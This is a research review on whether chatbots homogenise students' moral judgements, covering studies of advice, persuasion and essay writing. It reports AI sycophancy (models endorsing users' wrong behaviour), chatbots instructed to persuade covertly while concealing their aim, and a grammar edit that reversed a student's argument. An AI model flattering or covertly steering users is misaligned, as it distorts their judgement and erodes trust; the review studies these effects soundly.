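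In one experiment, researchers trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on about 950 general example answers and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five test topics. The model still favoured one comparison for four of the five topics, such as a river for time. Adding one example of the favoured comparison raised its share to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model adopted an implausible metaphor only after the researchers added five to seven copies of it.

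Changing the prompt could also make base models converge without further training. Given only the opening of a sentence about time, Llama 3.1 compared time to things as varied as rubber bands and worms. When the text before it began with "Sure! Happy to help", 87 per cent of the completions compared time to a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85 per cent of completions, and Qwen3 did so in 76 per cent. All three models compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge more often than to anything else. Each model was thus repetitive, but the models agreed with one another only on some topics.

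Parikh found a similar sequence with one-word answers. In the largest model whose training stages were published, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23 per cent before assistant training to 54 per cent after imitation, and was 57 to 58 per cent in later stages. Part of that rise comes from learning to answer questions at all. Base models already gave the most common answer the highest probability, out of about six popular candidates, in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance.

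Together, the two studies suggest that assistant training mostly exposes and strengthens preferences a model already has. This training still matters, because the base models gave varied answers until something made them behave like assistants. Later training on ranked answers appears to add little in these models.

Other results show that companies can change a model's answers by training the base version further. The base version of Parikh's largest staged model never picked "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but it did so 14 per cent of the time after imitation training. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 share the same base, but one gave eight identical answers in each of 35 categories and the other did so in only 7.

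It is uncertain how far this applies to moral views. Fortier and colleagues tested metaphors on five topics and ran their training experiments on one small model. Earlier work on contested political and social questions also found that imitation shaped models' answers more than ratings did, but it concluded that most of the stances came from the example answers. The two findings are compatible if one odd example has little effect but thousands of consistent ones have a large one. In that case, a company could deliberately give its model a distinctive moral outlook.

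### Agreement between models on moral dilemmas

Only a handful of studies from 2026 measure agreement between models on moral dilemmas, and they use different questions and measures. The most direct, Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), put 100 scenarios to five models, each from a different company, three American and two Chinese. With their reasoning modes off or at a minimum, all five models gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 79 scenarios. Any two models agreed on about 90 per cent of all the scenarios.

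Agreement on the other 21 scenarios looks close to chance, partly because Madur selected those scenarios for disagreement. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. When five models choose between two verdicts, a four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement and a three-to-two split leaves four, so the average implies that the models split four to one on about 15 scenarios and three to two on about 6. The 21 scenarios included pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, torturing a suspect to find a bomb and editing the genes of future children.

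Suppose 100 students divide evenly among the five chatbots and each student adopts the verdict they get. The effective number of verdicts would be 1 in the 79 cases where all the chatbots agree, 1.65 where one differs from the other four, and 1.96 where they split three to two. If all the students used the same chatbot and got the same verdict, the number would always be 1. Teachers tend to choose contested cases for dilemma discussions, so using a mix of chatbots might preserve disagreement in the cases where teachers most want it. But many of Madur's scenarios are textbook classics whose standard answers the models may have learned, and agreement on an unfamiliar case like Mara's could be higher or lower.

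With reasoning turned on, the share of model pairs that agreed on the disputed scenarios rose from 54% to 67%, though the statistical evidence for this increase is weak. But in four cases that had been unanimous, one model now disagreed with the rest. In the one-word census, 22 of 25 models gave more conventional answers with reasoning on. Students who use models that reason by default may therefore get slightly more uniform advice.

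Madur didn't test people on the scenarios. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and each pair chose the same action about 65 to 69 per cent of the time. That is well below the models' 90 per cent, but the dilemmas were different, so the comparison only suggests that models agree with each other more than people do.

Machidon and colleagues gave people and models the same questions. The three leading models' reasons mostly overlapped more than people's did, but those of four smaller open models were less uniform. On questions about what people deserve, two of the open models gave the same reason 57 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for two people. But the models misread some cases in the same way. One item asks whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Two of three people called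 the excuse irrelevant to paying the toll, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across the questions about duties, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, and the models cited it much less often than people did. If Mara had promised her friend to keep quiet, several chatbots might all give that promise too little weight, and switching between them wouldn't correct the error.

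Agreement was lower in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Qwen 2.5 scored only 0.32 to 0.44 with each of the other three models. Rewording the dilemmas flipped some verdicts but raised average agreement slightly, by 0.6 percentage points, because many of the flips made an outlying model match the others.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 Reddit posts into 15,000 questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values, such as security or benevolence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each of ten values. The correlation between any two models' totals was 0.99 or 1.00, where 1 means a perfect match in the pattern. Among 47 Americans, correlations between pairs ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

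These totals overstate how much the models agreed, since two models could choose benevolence equally often but on different dilemmas. Each person also answered only about 107 questions, so chance made the human profiles look more different than they were. Even so, the average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. On this measure, every model ranked values much as the average person did. None resembled the people who differed most from the average, so a student would be more likely to find unusual priorities in a classmate than in a chatbot.

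Models also seem to express similar priorities across languages. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories and found that the models' morals were more alike across languages than people's. The models overused widely shared values such as security and benevolence and underused contested ones such as power. Readers still preferred the models' morals to those written by people, although among the human-written morals they favoured ones from their own culture.

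### Where companies' models differ

Models disagree more when a request forces them to sacrifice one value for another. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 such requests and gave them to twelve models from four companies. Another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each response favoured each value. Responses diverged substantially across most of the models for more than 70,000 of the requests, or just under a quarter.

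The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, and many were for help with a task rather than moral advice. One was for an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. But the models differed in consistent ways. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Gemini models tended to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found consistent differences between companies' models in how much weight they gave to concerns such as loyalty and care. Most of the models still leaned the same way, giving more weight than US adults do to the concerns that liberals emphasise and less to the concerns that conservatives emphasise. That study used few questions and few responses.

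Different companies' chatbots can also differ in whether they answer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), six models responded to 100 requests that involved a conflict of values. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of answering 60 of them, and Llama 3.3 70B did so for 42. GPT-5 asked for clarification on 5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every request directly. One student who asks about Mara might therefore get a verdict immediately, while another first has to explain how close the two friends are or whether he has copied before. The second student has to decide which facts matter, and students who supply different facts may get different advice from the same model.

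## Experiments on moral advice from models

Chatbots that give similar answers can narrow students' views only if students adopt those answers. Researchers have tested whether people adopt advice by giving them some on moral dilemmas and recording their verdicts. The advice clearly influences people, but nearly all of these studies report how far the average verdict moved, and very few examine whether the verdicts became more alike.

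### The footbridge experiments

The earliest of these experiments used the dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

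*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) describes an experiment, published in 2023, in which the same researchers showed people these answers. Of those who read ChatGPT's advice in favour of the sacrifice, 63 per cent said pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25 per cent of those who read its advice against. When the researchers attributed the answers to a moral adviser and did not mention ChatGPT, the figures were 72 and 17 per cent.

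The 2025 paper tests whether it was ChatGPT's arguments that persuaded people. The researchers took one answer for each side and made a second version of each that kept only the recommendation. They analysed the verdicts of 1,269 people from a US online panel, each of whom had read one version.

| Named adviser | Argument included | Judged pushing right after advice to push | Judged pushing right after advice not to push |
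|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument made no statistically detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any way out of them.

Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral adviser. For advice with an argument, the ratings were 4.31 and 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6. Yet they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people took the advice first and justified it to themselves afterwards. Alternatively, people may expect little of a chatbot, so a decent paragraph impresses them more. If the researchers are right, a student's explanation of why she agrees with a chatbot is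 poor evidence of what persuaded her.

The experiment had no group that judged the case without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people. It also counted only participants who later correctly identified their adviser and the advice. People who barely read the advice were probably more likely to fail that check, so the results may overstate its influence on ordinary readers.

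### Labels, track records and reasons

Landes and colleagues used everyday dilemmas instead of asking whether to push someone off a bridge, a choice few students will ever face. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

In their first study, 189 UK adults considered six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice for either the selfish or the unselfish option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from ChatGPT and others it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point slider than people who read unselfish advice. The stated source made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

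With so few people, however, the estimate of the label's influence has a margin of error of about 11 points, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself. In the footbridge experiments, the gap between the two kinds of advice was always wider under the human label. It was 55 points versus 38 in the 2023 experiment, then 57 versus 43 with arguments and 59 versus 54 without. A chatbot label may therefore weaken the effect of moral advice somewhat, but people still follow it.

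The second study tested whether an adviser's past performance matters. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then judged the dilemma again after seeing advice on it. For some participants, the researchers had instructed AdviceAI to be useless. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the quality of this version at −33 on average, on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the useful version.

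Both groups then saw the same sensible advice about the dilemma, and it influenced both. The gap between judgments after selfish and unselfish advice was about 24 points in the group that had the useful version and 29 points in the group that had the useless one. Allowing for sampling error, the useless version could have reduced the advice's effect by at most about a fifth. Students who have caught a chatbot making silly mistakes may be no less open to its moral advice.

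In the third study, 663 people saw selfish advice in one of three forms. One gave good reasons, one gave a recommendation and then neutrally restated the dilemma, and one gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding good reasons did not make the advice detectably more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from that option, but the researchers hadn't listed this among their predictions before the study, so it needs confirming.

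The finding that good reasons add nothing is uncertain. Based on the published averages, advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation, with a margin of error of about 4. Good reasons could therefore add nothing or double the effect. In the footbridge experiment, bare recommendations did slightly better than reasoned ones, so a large benefit seems unlikely, at least when the reasons are only a few sentences long.

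Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. But a recommendation can also prompt people to think of their own reasons. Someone who reads "sell it online" just after the restated dilemma has reminded them of the higher price may start to consider what else the extra $100 could buy. If students defer, their verdicts could converge while their moral repertoires stay the same, but if they think of their own reasons, they could reach the same verdict for different ones.

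Most participants in the third study said the advice had not affected their answers. Surveys that ask students whether chatbots influence their moral views will probably understate the influence too.

### One adviser for many people

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) reports four more studies in which advice from an AI and from a person had similar effects. The studies covered both life-and-death and everyday dilemmas. In the last study, participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. They were much less likely to stick to their first decision when the advice opposed it.

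If a chatbot is about as persuasive as a person, it threatens one student's independence no more than a persuasive flatmate does. The special risk is that one source reaches many people. To illustrate this with the footbridge results, suppose 100 students each consult a different friend, half the friends recommend pushing the stranger, and friends are as persuasive as ChatGPT was with arguments. Then 70 per cent of the students advised to push and 27 per cent of those advised against it approve of pushing. That is 48 or 49 students, and the effective number of verdicts is 2. If all 100 students are just as suggestible but instead consult a chatbot that advises against pushing, 27 approve and the effective number is 1.79.

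The ChatGPT of 2022 would have worked more like the group of friends, because its advice favored different sides on different occasions. Developers have good reason to remove such inconsistency, but doing so means that users all get the same advice instead of advice that varies at random.

Consulting advisers who disagree may not fully solve the problem, because students who hear both sides could still move in the same direction. In another of Wolff's studies, participants received advice from an AI and a person at the same time. They mostly followed the advice when the two agreed, but when the two disagreed, they went by what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, regardless of who gave it. Some kinds of advice may also be easier to accept than others. Across nine life-and-death dilemmas, advice to follow a moral rule increased the number of people who did so, but advice to sacrifice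 one person for the greater good had little effect.

That result conflicts with the 2025 footbridge experiment, in which at least 70 per cent of people who read advice to push approved of pushing. Krügel and colleagues used only one dilemma and excluded people who misremembered the advice, which might explain part of the difference.

### When people can argue back

Experiments that change only the label on a text give people no chance to reply to it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial position. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many of them thought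 an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

In a conversation, the label can make the AI more influential. For students' moral education, losing practice in arguing may matter as much as changing their opinions. A student who explains to Mara's other friends why Mara shouldn't report him has to find reasons, hear objections and answer them. If the student sees no point in arguing with a chatbot, she gets less of that practice even if she keeps her view.

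Real conversations also differ in what the adviser can say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when these experts had chosen and researched their issues beforehand. The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

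It is uncertain how well this advantage carries over to moral dilemmas, which often depend less on information than on how much each consideration matters. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that in experiments on conspiracy theories, an AI was much less persuasive without evidence and reasoned argument. Shortening its replies or telling participants that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. By contrast, removing the reasons from moral advice hardly changed its effect. This difference may exist because conspiracy theories rest on factual claims that evidence can contradict. The format could also explain it, because the moral advice was a short text and the conspiracy experiments used conversations.

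### A chatbot that argued towards the middle

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how live conversations with a chatbot affected the moral judgments of 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating each act, participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about neutral subjects, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all the acts again.

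In the moral conversations, the chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked one of the two at random. Its instructions prohibited it from revealing which one it was promoting.

Of the 47 people who completed the study, 26 had received both kinds of argument. Their average ratings changed as follows.

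| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for leniency (first rating above 5) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Argument for strictness (first rating below 5) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral subject | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The gap between the high and low ratings shrank from 4.3 points to 2.7 straight after the conversations. The researchers had set up the chatbot to push high ratings down and low ratings up, so the gap would shrink whenever it succeeded. Ordinary chatbots don't follow this rule, so the result doesn't show that they narrow people's views. However, a teacher who sets up a chatbot to challenge whatever each student thinks would be using almost the same rule, and might unintentionally move the class's views towards the middle.

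High and low ratings can also move closer together without any persuasion, through regression to the mean. A rating reflects a person's settled view, but also chance influences such as a passing mood or a hasty reading. Chance is more likely to have raised a rating above 5 than to have lowered it, so these ratings tend to be lower the second time. Ratings below 5 tend to be higher the second time because chance is more likely to have lowered them.

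The steady average in the neutral conversations doesn't rule out a narrowing of views, because it mixes high and low ratings. Suppose half the ratings fall from 7.5 to 7.1 and half rise from 3.3 to 3.7. Every rating moves towards the middle, but the average stays at 5.4.

Teng and colleagues recognised this problem and, in a supplementary analysis, split the neutral conversations by first rating. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved in the moral group but not detectably in either half of the neutral group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for strictness (p = 0.008) and barely so for leniency (p = 0.045). This is reasonable evidence that the chatbot moved people in both directions, and by more than regression to the mean would.

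The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral group also fell (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, which they take as a sign that persuasion persisted. But the neutral ratings fell significantly more, so the difference between the groups must have shrunk. A test of persistence would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups, but the supplement compares only the second rating with the last. The researchers also describe the effect as growing stronger over time, although the ratings straight after the conversation and two weeks later did not differ significantly.

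Another drawback of the neutral conversations as a comparison is that they were about pets. Five minutes of balanced discussion about the teacher with the ruler might also soften an extreme rating. To separate covert persuasion from the effect of thinking aloud, the study would need a group that discussed the same act with a chatbot that didn't steer them either way.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

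In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested chatbot persuasion when the subject was not guaranteed to come up, unlike in a five-minute laboratory conversation. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

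Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because chatbots can't force users into a persuasive conversation.

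Schools can remove part of that protection. If a teacher tells students to discuss Mara's case with a chatbot, the subject comes up every time. The students would resemble the group that had the open conversation, except that an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to persuade them.

Studies disagree on whether that exception makes the conversation harmless. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models changed people's political opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side, but that ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. In the voice conversations of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, a model changed opinions even without instructions to persuade. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots also shifted people's priorities,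 even though they were instructed not to recommend anything.

*The AI's Poker Face* also reports that when the model had no instructions to persuade, people who initially disagreed with it moved more than those who already agreed. The averaging model predicts this pattern, which would narrow the spread of views among people who use the same chatbot. The pattern also appeared in one of the two versions where the model argued for a side, but not reliably in the other.

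A single conversation matters more if its effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a political conversation remained after a month. Suppose a student has one such conversation a month, always pushing in the same direction, and 40 per cent of each shift remains when the next one begins. If that remainder is permanent, the combined effect of ten conversations is more than four times the effect of one. If it keeps fading at the same rate, the combined effect never exceeds about 1.7 times the effect of one. A single follow-up after a month isn't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

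### Flattery and hardened differences

Sycophancy works against narrowing, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone gives different people different answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

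Three experiments with 2,405 US participants compared flattering replies with critical ones. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where others had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single reply. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants then rated how right they felt they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

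| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, flattering vs critical | Willingness to repair, flattering vs critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent after flattering ones. Labelling the replies as AI or human again made no detectable difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, although they trusted replies labelled as AI less. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to return for more advice after receiving them.

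The experiments didn't directly measure whether people became less open to other views. But flattering replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, so readers had less opportunity to consider it. The experiments also had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the results can't show how much of each difference came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them less sure.

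Flattery from a model could widen the spread of verdicts, and criticism could narrow it. Suppose Mara reports her friend and the two fall out. On a scale from 1 (the friend is right) to 7 (Mara is right), she chooses 5 and he chooses 3. In the live chats, flattered participants ended up about one point surer of themselves than criticised ones. Suppose flattery adds half a point and criticism subtracts half a point. Flattering chats would then move Mara to 5.5 and her friend to 2.5, leaving them 3 points apart instead of 2. Critical chats would move them to 4.5 and 3.5, leaving them 1 point apart.

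When a model flatters two students who disagree, each becomes surer of their own view, as if the model held a more extreme version of it, and the students move further apart. This preserves variety, but few teachers would welcome it, because neither student learns why the other disagrees.

Flattery probably has less effect on class exercises. A student who asks about a fictional Mara isn't describing her own behaviour, so the chatbot can't approve of it, although it may still agree with an opinion she states. Chatbots might therefore make students' verdicts on assigned cases more alike while hardening their positions in their own quarrels. The reasons students give could become more alike in both settings. Models often appeal to autonomy, so they might tell Mara and her friend alike that they were entitled to put their own needs first.

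### Average shifts and the spread of verdicts

The same amount of persuasion can have different effects on the spread of students' views. Suppose a class of 100 is evenly split over whether Mara should report her friend, and a chatbot is as persuasive as the open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment. If it argues to every student that Mara should report her friend, the split becomes 71 to 29 and the effective number of verdicts falls from 2 to 1.83. If it argues against each student's view, 10 or 11 students on each side switch, and the class stays evenly split. About 21 students change their minds in both cases.

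People can become less alike even when they all receive the same advice, as the third study by Landes and colleagues suggests. Unusually, the paper reports standard deviations as well as averages. Before the advice, people who would read good reasons or a bare recommendation averaged 25.3 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (unselfish), with a standard deviation of 31.5. Afterwards, they averaged 16.9, with a standard deviation of 34.8. The variance rose by about 22 per cent, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 443 people.

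Most participants initially favoured the unselfish choice, but the advice favoured the selfish one. Some probably changed their views a lot while others ignored the advice, which would have spread their views further apart. Unselfish advice might have narrowed them instead, by moving the remaining participants towards the majority. On the Reddit dilemmas, models mostly sided with the majority when people largely agreed, so ordinary chatbots may narrow views more often than this experiment suggests.

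How much variety students lose by sharing an adviser also depends on what advice they would otherwise get. Suppose half of a large group of students get selfish advice and half get unselfish advice, and this moves the averages of the two halves 24 points apart, as in the second study. If the standard deviation within each half is 34.8, the variance across the whole group is about 12 per cent higher than if everyone had received the same advice. Replacing the two opposed advisers with one would remove that extra variance in a single round. An experiment would need more than 2,000 students in each group to detect this difference reliably, and the footbridge experiment had 1,269 people in total.

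## Writing about moral questions with a model

Ethics courses often teach and grade moral reasoning through essays. A student who takes a chatbot's advice still has to put it into words, but one who has the chatbot write the essay can hand in a moral argument they never believed.

### Text, stated position and later view

Suppose Ben thinks Mara should stay silent about her friend. He asks a chatbot for an essay on the case, changes a few words and hands in an argument that she should give her friend a week to own up. His essay may now resemble his classmates' essays, and the position it states differs from the one he held that morning. But if the case came up again in a month, he might still say that Mara should stay silent.

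The wording of students' essays, the positions they state and the views they later hold can each change without the others. If every student uses a chatbot only to edit their prose, the essays may become more alike while the stated positions stay as varied as before. If every student submits the chatbot's verdict and then forgets it, their stated positions converge but their later views don't. A student might also adopt the chatbot's view after writing an essay against it.

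Researchers compare the text of essays, have people or models judge which side each essay takes, and ask the writers afterwards what they think. Only the writers' answers bear directly on whether students' moral views have narrowed.

### The arguments in model-written essays

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays that people and models wrote on the same public questions. The human essays were 1,039 short responses to 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. Models from five companies wrote 23,381 essays without human help, so these resemble what a student gets by handing over the whole task.

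A separate model extracted each essay's main argument and marked which arguments in the same debate substantially overlapped. In the basic test, the five models were given only the question, and the researchers picked one representative argument for each model. In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 per cent of the human arguments were unique, meaning that they overlapped with no other human argument. For the models, the figure was 3.4 per cent. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6 per cent for the humans and 18.4 per cent for the models.

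Larger groups contain more overlaps, so the researchers calculated how often each argument would stand alone in a random sample of up to five writers. If two of nine writers make the same argument, a sample of five that includes one of them omits the other writer half the time, so each writer's argument counts as half unique.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models wrote that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop anxiously pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about teaching people to wash their hands, about advertisers who exploit social anxiety, and about religious purification as a search for the sacred.

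A set of essays with a low unique rate can still contain several arguments. If 30 essays form either two camps of 15 or 15 pairs, none is unique, but the effective number of arguments is 2 in the first case and 15 in the second. Picking one representative argument per model also discards that model's rarer answers. Editors had invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would disagree. Thirty students who have attended the same lectures would probably vary less in their arguments, so the gap in a classroom is likely to be smaller.

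The models also gave similar reasons. In 16 debates where enough people and models made the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of people's supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. People used specific cases and concrete measures more often than the models did. On cybersecurity, for example, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while a model wrote about the costs that breaches impose on the public. In Mara's case, a model might similarly appeal to the integrity of academic institutions where a student would mention the classmate who came second for the scholarship.

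Asking for variety helped only partly. When the researchers told each model to write a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, between 45 and 82 per cent of its main arguments were unique, depending on the model. But a typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five together covered 98 per cent of the arguments that several people had made and 68 per cent of those that only one person had made. Many of the new arguments matched nothing the human contributors had written. A student who asks for an original angle may therefore get an argument that none of her classmates would have thought of, but she may not agree with it.

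Giving the model a person's outlook also had a limited effect. The researchers gave it a human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and asked for an essay from that person's perspective. When the same model wrote as different people who shared a main argument, 18.4 per cent of its supporting arguments were unique. Students who tell a chatbot about themselves and their opinion may still get many of the same reasons as their classmates.

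The models were less uniform in which side they took, at least in total. Across debates with two clear sides, they supported the proposition in 56 per cent of essays, opposed it in 35 per cent and stayed neutral in 9 per cent. The human figures were 50, 43 and 7 per cent, and the effective number of stances was about 2.5 for both. But these totals combine 97 debates, so they could look balanced even if the models all took the same side within each debate, supporting some propositions and opposing others.

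Automatic marking could add to the narrowing. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, some of which developers use to train models on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over those with unique ones. When comparing human essays, an evaluator designed to judge the quality of arguments favoured the common ones in 62 per cent of debates. An argument may be common because it is good, but a school that marks essays with such a tool could give students another reason to hand in the usual answer.

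### Full drafting and light editing

Some students use a model for only part of a writing task. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 US adults to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who generated less than 40 per cent of their text with the model or none at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

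A model judged which side each essay took. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users of a language model than among people who wrote without one. This is a relative increase. For example, if 20 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 34 in 100 of the heavy users' essays would be.

The model may not have caused all of that difference. The experiment assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. Those without a firm opinion had more reason to let it write for them, and some of them might have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. But if light users were neutral as often as people who wrote alone, the 55 would have about a third more neutral essays than the 45, and an experiment with 100 people couldn't reliably detect that difference.

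An increase in neutral essays can also mean more variety or less, depending on the measure. Suppose 45 per cent of unaided essays say yes, 45 per cent say no and 10 per cent are neutral. If the neutral share rises by 68.9 per cent and the other two shrink equally, the effective number of stances increases from 2.6 to 2.8, because a rare stance has become more common. But if yes counts as 1, neutral as 0 and no as −1, the variance falls from 0.90 to 0.83, because fewer essays take opposing sides.

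Heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns as unaided ones, and they relied more on statistics and expert opinion and less on personal experience. If Sliwa is right that first-hand experience contributes to moral understanding, an ethics essay loses something when it replaces the story of a brother who lied with a general claim about trust.

Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as people who wrote without the model. Light users mostly asked the model for information or advice and did the writing themselves. Their essays were similar in meaning to those written without the model, and they felt the essays were their own.

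Asking a model for light edits is riskier than that result suggests. Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the feedback to three models, with instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to expanding the essay.

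The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' were larger and repeatedly moved essays towards support for self-driving cars. In general revisions, even Claude Haiku, which made the mildest changes of the three models, changed the vocabulary far more than the students had.

In one draft, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was told to correct the grammar. It changed the student's reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means the opposite, but kept the conclusion. A tired student could easily miss the change.

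The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. The students also had no chance to reject the models' edits. But the example weakens the reassuring result from the experiment on metaphors, where variety survived as long as people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording. Whether the student or the model rewrites the sentences may matter more than how small a change the student asks for.

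The number of assistants may also matter. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), people wrote essays alone, with one general assistant or with two assistants in different roles. One essay question was what students should learn at school. AI help improved the essays, but ideas varied more across writers with two assistants than across writers with one. The two assistants were also different models, so either the roles or the mix of models could explain the greater variety.

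*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Using the model made their essays more similar to one another and less varied in content. The paper's own analysis, of essays that a model had rewritten, found that their structure converged but their range of perspectives widened.

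### When the model knows the writer's opinion

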